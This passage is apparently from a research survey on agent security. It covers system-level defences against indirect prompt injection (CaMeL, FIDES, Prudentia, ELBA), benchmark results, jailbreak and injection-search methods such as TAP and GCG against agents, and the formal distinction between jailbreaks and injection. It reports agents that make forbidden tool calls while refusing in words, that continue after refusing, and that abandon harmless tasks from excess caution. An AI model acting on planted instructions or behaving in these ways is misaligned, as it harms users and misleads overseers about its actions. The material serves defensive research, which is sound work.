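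In the schedule example, the planning model calls the quarantined model to tidy the calendar, receives a name such as \$VAR, and calls the email tool with \$VAR as the message. The software inserts the actual text when it makes the call. The planted instruction can manipulate only the quarantined model, so the worst result is again a misleading email to the boss. The risk is greater if the assistant also has to find the boss's address in an untrusted document, because the quarantined model could then supply the stranger's address.

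CaMeL, a 2025 system, was designed to close this gap. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's planning model writes a short program, and the software that runs it records where each value came from and who may read it. A policy then allows or denies each tool call based on these records. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the idea to agents that operate a computer through screenshots. The planning model writes a program with loops and branches before any screenshots are read, and a quarantined model reads them as the program runs.

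### Labels for integrity and confidentiality

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data.

When the software combines data, it also combines the labels, an operation written $\sqcup$. The result is untrusted if any part of it was, and only people who may read every part may read the result:

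$$\mathbf{T}\sqcup\mathbf{U}=\mathbf{U}\qquad\qquad\{A,B,C\}\sqcup\{B,C,D\}=\{B,C\}$$

A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its context, because the software can't determine which parts of the context influenced the output. Before each tool call, the software can apply two rules. The trusted-action rule allows a call only if the model generated it in a trusted context. The permitted-flow rule allows a call to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

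Costa and colleagues allowed any call to send email that satisfied at least one of the two rules. For adding people to a calendar event, they used a stricter policy that requires both. The table shows how the two policies apply to the schedule example, assuming that only the user may read the inbox and the calendar, except for one meeting shared with its attendees.

| Proposed email | Planning model has read the calendar | Recipient may read the contents | One rule is enough | Both rules required |
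|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule to the boss | no | no | allowed | blocked |
| Schedule to the boss | yes | no | blocked | blocked |
| Newest email to the stranger | yes | no | blocked | blocked |
| Time of the shared meeting to its attendees | yes | yes | allowed | blocked |

In the first row, private data goes to someone who isn't on its list of readers, but the user asked for it to be sent. The second row has the same harmless email, which the software blocks because the planning model has now read untrusted text and the labels don't show whether the user or the stranger prompted the call.

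FIDES therefore tries to keep the planning model's context trusted. When a tool returns both trusted and untrusted data, the software leaves the trusted fields visible and hides the rest in variables. The planning model can query a quarantined model about a variable or open the variable itself. Opening it makes the context untrusted, which restricts later tool calls.

Sometimes the planning model needs only one fact about the hidden text, such as whether any of three emails contains a meeting request. Costa and colleagues suggest forcing the quarantined model to answer yes or no. That answer is a single bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy might let the planning model act on it. An attacker could still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong answer.

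Labels don't fully prevent leaks when an agent replies to an attacker's email. If satisfying one rule is enough, the software sends the reply, including anything hidden in it, because the user asked for a reply and the model chose that call in a trusted context. If both rules must hold, the software blocks the leak, but it also blocks an honest reply based on emails the original sender isn't allowed to read.

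### A guarantee for every possible output

The check doesn't involve judging the model's output. Let $c$ be the model's context, $\ell(c)$ its integrity label and $M$ the model, which can be any function that turns a context into a reply or a tool call. Under the trusted-action rule,

$$\text{for every } M:\quad \ell(c)=\mathbf{U}\;\Rightarrow\;M(c)\text{ triggers no consequential action}$$

This holds because the context determines the output's label, regardless of what the output contains. Suppose the stranger's invitation contained an adversarial suffix that let the stranger dictate every token the model wrote from then on. The stranger could make the model request any tool call, but the request would be labelled untrusted and the software would block it.

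Repeated attempts don't help the attacker either, though they do against defences that rely on the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Injections succeeded 4.7 percent of the time when the attacker had one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred.

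The guarantee assumes that the model was sound to begin with. The software trusts the calls the planning model writes before reading any untrusted data, because the attacker has no influence on them. A model sabotaged during training could make a harmful call at that point and pass the check. A model that hasn't been sabotaged can also misunderstand the user.

The confidentiality guarantee is narrower too. It covers the data an agent sends, but not what an observer can infer from which calls it makes. For example, if an agent opened a particular public web page only when the user had a medical appointment, the page's owner would learn about the appointment without receiving any calendar data. Costa and colleagues decided against a stronger guarantee because it would effectively forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret.

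### Testing agents by their side effects

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has become the usual test for these defences. It simulates an office workspace, a travel agency, a bank and the messaging service Slack, with a total of 74 tools and 97 user tasks. Each setting has its own attacker goals, such as sending a security code to a stranger, and the test pairs every goal with every user task in that setting. The bank, for example, has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, which makes 144 cases. The first version had 629 cases, and Hofer and colleagues now put the number at more than 900.

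The attacker's text sits in places that an outsider could plausibly write to, such as the body of an email. After each run, a short program checks the simulated data to see whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

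Researchers usually report three figures from AgentDojo:

- the share of user tasks completed when there is no attack
- the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task under attack, without any side effects the attacker wanted
- the attack success rate

One of the first defences tested was a tool filter. Before the model reads any data, it picks the tools it will need, and the software disables the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails then can't send any. With GPT-4o, this lowered the attack success rate to 7.5 percent. But in 17 percent of cases, the tools required for the user's task were also enough for the attack. For example, an assistant that has to email a schedule to the boss could still email it to a stranger.

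### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a tool filter and a basic planner, which puts every tool result straight into the model's context. They used GPT-4o as the model and the strongest of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks. They counted 152 successful attacks against the basic planner without policy checks, 20 against the tool filter, and none against FIDES with policy checks.

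AgentDojo's programs counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers rejected all three after reading the transcripts. Across the planners they tested, they rejected such counts because the software had blocked the tool call, the policy allowed the resulting action (such as adding a calendar event with no other participants), or the attack had changed only the agent's text.

The basic planner also stopped every attack when the same policy checks were on, and 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES when they were off. So the checks provided the security, and the advantage of FIDES is that it can finish more of the user's tasks with them on. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, using OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

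| Setting | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Workspace | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |
| Average of the four | 84.0 | 44.4 | 60.8 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 16 percent more tasks than the basic planner. This figure is the difference in percentage points between the last two columns. With GPT-4o, the difference was 8 points. In both comparisons, the basic planner had to pass the same checks as FIDES. The completion rate of FIDES with o1 was about 23 points lower than that of an unprotected agent.

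Some of that loss is intended. In more than 40 percent of the banking and Slack tasks, the right action depends on the contents of the data. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill described in a file. The agent has to read the file to find out whom to pay, but reading it makes the context untrusted, so the software blocks the payment. Otherwise, anyone who could alter the file could choose who got the money. Other failures were the model's own mistakes, such as mixing up variable names, and became less common with the better model.

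### What the policies leave open

An agent can pass the checks and still act unwisely. In one banking task, the user asked for the password to be changed if there had been a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions from the model because outsiders could write them. Based only on the amounts, the model classified a large transaction as suspicious and changed the password. The software allowed the change because no untrusted data had reached the model.

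The agent's final reply to the user is also unprotected, since Costa and colleagues don't count it as a consequential action. One attack in the travel setting gets the assistant to recommend a particular place as gorgeous and well worth a visit. The policies don't stop this attack because it involves no tool call. The software marks the text as coming from an untrusted source, so an application could show the user a warning or withhold the text, but the user may still act on bad advice.

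Someone also has to write the policies and supply the labels. For their test, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. This is a reasonable way to test whether the checks work, but it means that the labels given to FIDES already covered every place an attack could come from. A company that deploys an agent has to identify those places itself. It may also list the wrong readers for a piece of data. Costa and colleagues listed an email's sender and recipients as its readers, although someone may have shared it more widely.

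In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced that developers could use FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed version treats data as trusted by default if a developer forgets to label it, which could let an attack through. An attack can also get through when a user pastes in text from a malicious website, because the software treats everything the user enters as trusted.

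### Fewer approvals

Many commercial agents ask the user to approve each consequential action. This can stop attacks, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is therefore unfair to system-level defences, because the agent under strict policies acts entirely on its own, while the unprotected agent would, in practice, keep stopping to ask for approval.

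They measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most $k$ requests for human approval. For $n$ tasks, with $v_i$ as the number of calls in task $i$ that need approval,

$$\text{TCR@}k=\frac{\text{number of tasks completed with } v_i\le k}{n}$$

A basic agent needs approval for every consequential call, while an agent with labels needs it only for calls that fail the policy check. On AgentDojo, using OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini and no approvals, the basic agent completed 24.3 percent of tasks, FIDES completed 50.1 percent, and Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, completed 59.1 percent.

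Prudentia uses the same checks as FIDES but tells the model about the labels and policies, so the model can avoid opening a variable just before it needs to send something. The model can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals over all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2 percent against 75.7 percent).

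Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a set of injection attacks on agents that browse simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted a basic agent in 14.6 to 61.1 percent of cases, depending on the site and the model. None diverted Prudentia, which never had to ask for approval. The user tasks were easy for Prudentia, since an agent can upvote a post or leave a comment without reading any untrusted text. The approval counts on AgentDojo are also based on the assumption that users always make the right decision. Vouching for a whole email is riskier than approving one action if the user hasn't read the email carefully.

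### Assuming that the model has been fooled

Newer models often resist AgentDojo's standard attacks without an added defence. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, tested four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the Slack tasks, and all four resisted every standard attack even with policies switched off. A perfect score on those attacks is therefore now weak evidence that a defence works.

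To test the policies themselves, Zhou and colleagues made the attacks succeed against the model. In their system, ELBA, the main agent passes untrusted data to subagents. Whenever a subagent received data containing an injection, the researchers removed its real task, leaving only the attacker's instructions to follow. They ran 105 pairs of user tasks and attacks seven times each, for 735 cases per model.

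| Model | Attacks stopped, no policies | Attacks stopped with policies | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8% | 100% | 71.2% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6% | 100% | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.5% | 100% | 75.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5% | 100% | 67.2% | 40.0% |

AgentDojo's programs flagged 29 of the 2,940 runs with policies as successful attacks. In each, the agent had opened a fixed web address. The researchers reviewed these runs by hand and found that no data had leaked.

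ELBA's agents write programs in Haskell, a language whose type system can limit what a program does. A type checker rejects any program that could, for example, write to a file without permission, and the agent has to try again. Other rules depend on data that the agent gets only while the program runs, so ELBA uses labels to enforce them then. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs written by an agent. Like the argument for FIDES, their proof treats the model as an arbitrary function.

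With policies on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. Many of these tasks depend on untrusted data. CaMeL's planning model writes its whole program before it sees any data, while an ELBA agent can look at a result and then write more code. The extra model calls made ELBA take about three times as long.

Forcing the model to fail doesn't reveal mistakes in the policies or labels, which an attacker who knew the defence would look for. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tested system-level defences against adaptive attacks, which are written with knowledge of the defence, although such attacks had already broken most of the model-level defences that Nasr and colleagues examined. Narisetty's team used a small open model to test Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions.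 Progent lowered the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6 percent. The team tried only one handwritten adaptive attack, so a stronger one might do better. Some attacks still succeeded because a call can stay within the permissions and do what the attacker wants.

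## Jailbreak methods tried on agents

Attackers can reuse methods built for chatbots against agents in two situations. In the first, a third party uses a jailbreak search to improve an indirect prompt injection, which has to pull the agent away from its task. In the second, the user is the attacker and has to get past the agent's refusals to make it do something harmful.

### Searching for an injection

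Hofer and colleagues adapted two jailbreak methods to write injections for AgentDojo. GCG uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) is a black-box method that searches with language models. An attacker model writes several injections, the software plants each one in the simulated data and runs the agent, and an evaluator model scores the agent's first response from 1 to 10. TAP keeps the best candidates, and the attacker model uses their scores and the agent's replies and tool calls to write new variations. The evaluator gives credit for partial progress, such as a promise to send the email, so the scores distinguish near misses from other failures.

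For GCG, the researchers kept the attacker's instruction fixed and used the search to choose 15 tokens to go before it and 15 after it. The target was a sentence in which the agent agrees to the instruction, such as "I will delete all files in the directory".

The experiment used five user tasks and four attacker goals in each of AgentDojo's four settings, for 80 pairs in total. Each search was run four times, and each resulting injection was tried six times. In the single-task version, the attacker knows exactly what the user will ask and what data the agent will find. In the universal version, the attacker searches for one wording that can wrap around any attacker goal and work during any user task. This search used 18 training pairs from three of the settings. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

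| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| GCG, single task | 23.0 | under 1 |
| GCG, universal | 24.1 | under 1 |
| TAP, single task | 44.6 | 4.5 |
| TAP, universal | 45.2 | 4.7 |

TAP did almost twice as well as GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, without needing its weights. A single-task search took about 0.6 hours with TAP and 1.5 hours with GCG. The gradient may not have helped GCG at all, because in two of the settings a version that proposed tokens at random succeeded about 33 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for ordinary GCG.

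On GPT-5, universal TAP succeeded in 4.7 percent of trials, but over four searches it broke 30 percent of the pairs at least once. Four tries at 4.7 percent each could reach 18.8 percent at most, so the 30 percent must also include successes from repeated trials of each injection. Single-task TAP had nearly the same success rate per trial but broke only about 14 percent of the pairs, so its successes were concentrated on fewer pairs.

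The GCG figures for GPT-5 come from injections that were found on small open models and hardly ever transferred. In a separate test, the researchers took injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. The universal ones succeeded 36.0 percent of the time on Qwen3-32B and 29.6 percent on the much larger Qwen3-235B, but only 7.7 percent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Model size mattered less than model family, which fits the link Angell and colleagues found between model similarity and jailbreak transfer.

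The two targets were also vulnerable to different kinds of injection. Qwen3-4B often followed a fake system alert on the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored such alerts but followed text that seemed to belong to the user's task. In one case, the user had asked about a bill, and the injection looked like the bill's payment instructions. GPT-5 flagged the account number as suspect and requested confirmation, but still used the attacker's details in its plan.

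Safety training hindered the attacker models too, which sometimes refused to write injections. A few wrote injections that warned the target not to trust them. With GPT-5 mini as the attacker, about 47 percent of failed searches ended in an empty or refused injection. The researchers lowered this to 23 percent by presenting the work as a defensive security test and making other changes. The choice of attacker model mattered most for universal injections. Replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 raised their success rate on Qwen3-4B from 10.7 to 45.2 percent.

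These attackers had some advantages that a real one might lack. TAP uses the agent's replies and tool calls to refine each new attempt. Someone who has only planted text in an email normally can't see those, and would probably have to rehearse on a similar agent. The agents also had no added defences. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so the 4.7 percent figure is weak evidence of how newer models would do.

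### Why a tool call is harder to force

Hofer and colleagues contrast their results with the success rates above 80 percent that jailbreak papers often report. The comparison is loose because the models and the scoring differ, but there are good reasons to expect a gap.

A jailbreak usually succeeds if the model starts by agreeing, because almost any on-topic answer will then do. An injection that makes an agent send an email has to produce a call to the right tool, with the right address and correctly formatted arguments. As an invented example, suppose an attack gives each required token a probability of 0.95. A five-token opening then has a probability of 0.77, and a 40-token tool call has a probability of 0.13. When GCG's target was the exact tool call, the attack succeeded about 5 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent when the target was a sentence of agreement.

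An agent that agrees to an attacker's request may still fail to carry it out. Only 52.3 percent of the attacks on Qwen3-4B that TAP's evaluator judged successful had changed the simulated data as the attacker wanted. A model can say it will send an email and then call the wrong tool, or stop after the first of several steps. A chatbot that has begun a forbidden answer only has to keep writing.

The injection also sits in the middle of text that the attacker does not control, which includes the user's request. On the office tasks, adversarial tokens on both sides of the injected instruction worked about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent when all 30 tokens came after it, as in an ordinary GCG suffix. GPT-5 often replied to an injection with a clarifying question, which stopped the attack because the attacker, unlike a jailbreaker, was not there to answer.

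Some models may resist injections just because they are bad at using tools. Gemma3-4B was harder to attack than Qwen3-4B, but it also completed fewer of the users' tasks when there was no attack.

### Asking the agent for harm

When the user is the attacker, agents have often been easier targets than chatbots. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser. Each task also has a chat version. For example, a chatbot might be asked to draft a deceptive email, while the agent is asked to write it in a webmail page and send it. Most tasks use imitation websites, so the agent can't harm anyone. The test counts the agent's attempts, whether or not they would have caused harm.

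Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o complied with 12 of the 100 requests as a chatbot and 74 as a browser agent. The researchers then tried four attacks on the requests that each agent had refused. The table shows the total percentage of requests each agent complied with, starting with the plain requests and adding one attack at a time.

| Agent's model | Plain request | With a reused GCG suffix | With rewording by people | Any method |
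|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 89 | 98 | 100 |
| o1-preview | 13 | 20 | 63 | 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 | 30 | 70 | 75 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11 | 14 | 40 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 17 | 73 | 75 |

The GCG suffix came from a search on smaller models. It worked on 15 of the 26 requests that the GPT-4o agent had refused but on only 3 of the 89 that the Claude 3 Opus agent had refused. Suffixes transfer just as unevenly between chatbots. People who reworded the requests succeeded more often than the suffix did with every model.

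Kumar and colleagues tested whether agents' long inputs or their tools explained the drop in refusals. Putting about 25,000 tokens of a web page in front of the chat requests raised the success rate only for Gemini 1.5, and giving the chatbots a list of tools made little difference. The researchers suggest that developers had not done safety training on agent tasks, which combine long inputs with tool use. This would be another case of mismatched generalization, in which a familiar request in plain English is part of an unfamiliar task. The gap did not appear in every model, and it was smallest for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1.

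Some agents refused a task and then continued with it. In one log, an agent apologised three times for being unable to help create an account with false details, then started filling in the name. The software allowed each agent up to ten steps, and a refusal did not necessarily end the run, so an agent could still act after refusing several times.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tests agents on longer tasks, each of which requires two to eight tools. It has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories of harm, and its simulated tools return prepared results. In one task, the agent has to find a seller of forged passports and order one by email. The scoring program checks whether the agent called the tools in the right order and wrote to the right address, and a language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. Unfinished tasks get partial credit, so a jailbreak that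 leaves the agent confused scores badly.

The researchers made small changes to a jailbreak template written for chatbots. The modified template raised GPT-4o's average harm score from 48.4 to 72.7 percent and cut its refusals from 48.9 to 13.6 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score was only 13.5 percent without a jailbreak, but the template raised it to 68.7 percent. The jailbroken agents kept most of their skill at multi-step tasks. A template doesn't garble the request, which may be why it avoided the large loss of ability, called the jailbreak tax, that some attacks on chatbots cause.

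### Newer models

BrowserART and AgentHarm tested models from 2024, and developers have since trained models specifically for agent work. The problem persisted in February 2026, when *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six newer models in simulated workplaces such as a drug company and a school. Users asked for data that the rules put off limits, usually with a jailbreak. The researchers ran each request with three system prompts: one that was neutral, one that told the model to check permissions first, and one that urged it to use its tools freely. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model made no forbidden tool call.

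| Model | Neutral prompt | Told to check permissions | Urged to use tools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |

Claude's lead came mostly from using tools less. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74 percent of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models stayed within the rules only 11 to 24 percent of the time. DeepSeek improved in the last column for the same reason, because it called fewer tools even though it was urged to call more. A few sentences from the application's developer changed GPT-5.2's rate by 57 percentage points, so a rate reported for the model alone is of little use.

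The study's main finding is that models can refuse in words while making the forbidden call. When GPT-5.2 was urged to use tools, 79.3 percent of its refusals came with such a call. The researchers scored the last message, after all the tool calls, so a model that opened a forbidden file and then declined to share it would count as one of these cases. In a third of the runs, software also blocked forbidden calls, and some of the refusals may only have reported that the call was blocked. Still, a test that checked only the final message would have marked all these runs as safe.

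In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the prompt was a jailbreak and that it would not go along with it. It then tried to read four passwords and keys because it expected the access controls to determine whether the user had permission. The software blocked these calls, but nothing would have blocked them in the runs without enforcement.

*SafePro*, a 2026 test on 275 professional tasks, supports the same conclusion. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that most models behaved unsafely in about half the tasks or more, although they could tell what was unsafe.

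*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models on tasks with no attacker. For example, a user might ask an agent to book a spa session for a client whose record says she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C, while another page gives the tub's temperature as 40°C. General-purpose open-weight models and several commercial ones, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3, took the harmful action in 17.5 to 91.6 percent of runs. When the user's instruction included a sentence explaining the danger, the range fell to 1.1 to 22.0 percent. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol did harm in at most 3.6 percent of runs, but in three of their five configurations they also completed only 24.2 to 65.5 percent of the harmless versions. Although these are not jailbreak results, they show that models released in 2026 can still take actions they can identify as harmful,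 and that some of the safest models do less harm partly because they complete fewer tasks.

### When the jailbreak stays in the context

An agent keeps reading its earlier messages as it works, so a jailbreak at the start of a task could affect tool calls much later. In *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a safety reminder can undo this effect. In one of their 192 tasks, the user asks an agent to compile a report on aircraft defects and to mark a cargo-door fault as deferred before an engineer has signed for it, which the rules forbid. The researchers stopped each agent partway through and made copies. They left the jailbreak text in some copies and replaced it in others with harmless text of similar length. They then gave each copy either a neutral reminder to review the remaining work or a reminder to check for harm and permissions.

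Eight open-weight models were tested, and the share of cases in which the agent took the forbidden action after both the neutral and the safety reminder ranged from 1.0 percent for Qwen3.6-27B to 85.7 percent for Qwen3-14B. The safety reminder could also keep an agent from finishing harmless tasks. In 13.1 percent of the harmless cases, Mistral-Small-24B finished the task after the neutral reminder but not after the safety one. These were about half of the harmless cases it had finished after the neutral reminder.

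Those percentages pool the copies with and without the jailbreak text, so they don't measure the jailbreak's effect. A breakdown in the paper's appendix separates the two. The table gives the number of cases in which the agent took the forbidden action after both reminders. Each model had 380 or 384 cases per column, so the last row, which totals three models, is out of 1,148.

| Model | Jailbreak text kept | Jailbreak text replaced |
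|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 50 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 12 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 54 | 68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 310 | 341 |
| Three other Qwen models together | 98 | 156 |

A lingering jailbreak seems to have made Mistral-Small and Gemma-3 behave much worse. It had a slight opposite effect on the Qwen models, and the totals across all eight models are almost equal, at 589 and 607. Qwen3-14B did what the user asked even when it was forbidden, so a jailbreak was hardly necessary. The jailbreak text may even have made the Qwen models more cautious, because the safety reminder also made them abandon more harmless tasks when that text was present (81, against 9 without it).

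### Chat results as a guide to agents

Refusal learned in chat carries over poorly to actions, although how poorly depends on the model. GPT-4o complied with 12 percent of harmful requests in chat and 74 percent in a browser, while Claude 3 Opus's chat figure was a better guide to its behavior as an agent. Finding out whether an agent will refuse a malicious user therefore requires testing it as an agent, with the system prompt and tools it will have in use.

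Chat results are an even weaker guide to injections, which often ask for something that a model has no reason to refuse, such as sending an email. A model could refuse every harmful request and still follow instructions in a fake invoice. It could also be easy to jailbreak but so bad at using tools that most injections fail. None of these studies ran the same attack on the same model in both settings, so we can't convert one kind of score into the other, and there is no obvious reason to expect a stable relationship between them.

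In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) classed about half of the attacks they reviewed as specific to agents, with no equivalent in chat. They classed about two in five as attacks on the underlying model that carry over to agents unchanged or get stronger. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran nine jailbreaks against agents built on two small open models and found that a defence could make the final reply safe while the agent's plans, memory or tool calls remained unsafe.

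## Whether jailbreaks and agent side effects are different problems

A jailbreak breaks a rule about content, because the model writes something its developer trained it not to write, whether or not anyone is hurt. When an agent sends or deletes something it shouldn't, it usually breaks a rule about authority, because nobody entitled to order the action did so, even if the words involved may be harmless.

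### Content and authority

Suppose an agent reads the sentence "Please send this month's sales figures to Dana". The agent should send the figures if its user typed the sentence, but not if a stranger wrote it in an email. A filter that checks only the words can't get both cases right. Instructions for making nerve gas are different, because a developer wants the model to withhold them from almost everyone.

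A defence against one attack therefore may not stop the other. A model that refused every forbidden request could still send the sales figures to the stranger, because it hasn't been trained to refuse requests to send sales figures. A user could still get the nerve agent instructions even if software blocked every unauthorised tool call, because the model can write them in a reply without calling a tool.

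The table compares a typical attack of each kind.

| | Jailbreak of a chatbot | Indirect prompt injection of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | Someone who can write to data the agent reads |
| Victim | Often a person outside the conversation | Usually the user or the user's employer |
| Channel | The user's own messages | Emails, web pages, files and other tool results |
| What is violated | The developer's rules on content | The user's authority over accounts and data |
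| Test of success | A person or a judge model reads the reply | A program checks what changed in the data |
| Guarantee available | Measured success rates and costs, but no proof | Proof that the software blocks certain calls whatever the model writes, if the labels and policies are right |

Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, drew a similar line in a March 2024 post, collected in his *Prompt injection* (2025). He defines jailbreaks as attempts to defeat the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injections as attacks on applications that join a developer's trusted text to untrusted text. He doesn't count an attack as prompt injection unless the application joins text this way. He named it after SQL injection, the equivalent flaw in databases.

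Willison cared about the distinction mainly because the two attacks differ in how much harm they can do. The most common harm from a jailbreak, he wrote, was an embarrassing screenshot, and he didn't think he had heard of a real crime that had depended on one. The harm from an injection depends on what the application can do. Injected text might make a translation app talk like a pirate, which harms nobody, or make an email assistant forward private files. He also warned companies about detectors sold as protection against injection but trained on jailbreaks. Such a detector might catch a disguised request for a napalm recipe but miss an email asking for the sales figures.

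Willison's estimate of the stakes has held up less well than his distinction. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. Willison's *16 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* (2026) reproduces the company's statement, which gives a suspected jailbreak of Fable 5 as the apparent reason. Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and said it had revealed only minor, already known flaws, but it still did the company far more harm than a screenshot would have.

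Rules for agents can do without any list of forbidden content. Meta's "Rule of Two", which Willison recommends, concerns what an agent is connected to. Until someone can reliably detect injections, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of the following:

- exposure to untrusted input
- access to sensitive systems or private data
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside

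Willison later noticed a gap in the list, since an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. A Meta researcher replied that the second item already covers access to any system that matters.

### A formal version

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the distinction as conditions on what an agent does. Let $p$ be the user's prompt and $o_0=H_p(p)$ the objective it expresses. The set $\mathbf{O}$ contains every objective that the agent may pursue at all. A jailbreak is an attempt to get the agent to pursue an objective outside that set:

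$$o_0\notin\mathbf{O}$$

In their example, a properly logged-in researcher asks a biology agent how to weaponise anthrax. Through safety training, the developer tries to teach the model where the boundary of $\mathbf{O}$ lies.

For indirect prompt injection, let $a_t$ be the agent's action at step $t$ and $\mathbf{s}$ the sources of the instructions that led to it. $\mathbf{S}_{\text{auth}}$ is the set of authenticated sources, such as the user. $H_a(a_t)$ is 1 if the action serves the user's objective and 0 if it doesn't. An injection has occurred if

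$$\exists\,s\in\mathbf{s}:\; s\notin\mathbf{S}_{\text{auth}}\quad\text{and}\quad H_a(a_t)=0$$

It matters both who wrote an instruction and whether it serves the user's task. If a user asks a cooking assistant to follow a recipe from a website, and the page says to bake at 350°F and to email the user's data to someone, both instructions come from an outsider, but only the first serves the task.

Siu and colleagues define direct prompt injection separately from jailbreaks. In direct prompt injection, the user overrides the developer's instructions to get something the safety rules permit, such as by persuading a customer service bot to reveal a confidential pricing algorithm. A company auditor might be entitled to that information, but Siu and colleagues hold that an agent should refuse to help with a bioweapon in every context.

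An indirect prompt injection can happen without anyone intending harm. Willison describes a chatbot that answered questions using the documentation for one of his programs. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil, because the release notes contained an example prompt requesting one. He called this an accidental indirect prompt injection. It also fits the formal definition, since the release notes had no authority over the chatbot and playing a gerbil did not help answer the question.

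The framework is harder to apply to smaller decisions within a task. In another example from Siu and colleagues, the user asks the assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains an instruction specifying which of the user's payment methods to use. Paying for ingredients serves the task, so $H_a=1$. The researchers still call this a violation, because only the user should choose how to pay.

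Their formula for a secure action doesn't give that result. It requires $H_a=1$ and also that either every source is authenticated or $H_a=1$. Meeting the first requirement always meets the second, so the check on sources never blocks anything by itself. The payment would go through unless a separate rule on data flows stopped it.

The example shows that authority has to cover the details of an action as well as its purpose. A recipe may set the oven temperature but may not determine which credit card is used. FIDES, the Microsoft system that labels data as trusted or untrusted, can block any purchase once the planning model has read the page, but this also blocks purchases the user would have wanted. A more precise rule would require identifying which text caused each part of an action. Siu and colleagues treat that ability, along with $H_a$, as an ideal that real defences can only approximate.

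### Four cases

The definitions classify simple attacks the same way but mixed attacks differently. The table shows how each definition classifies four cases and whether checks on tool calls would help.

| Case | Wei and colleagues | Willison | Siu and colleagues | Could checks on tool calls stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets forbidden text from a chatbot | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | No, there is no call |
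| A polite email makes an agent leak data | Not covered | Injection | Indirect injection | Yes |
| A planted document makes a model write forbidden text | Forbidden output, but the attacker isn't the user | Both | Indirect injection | No, there is no call |
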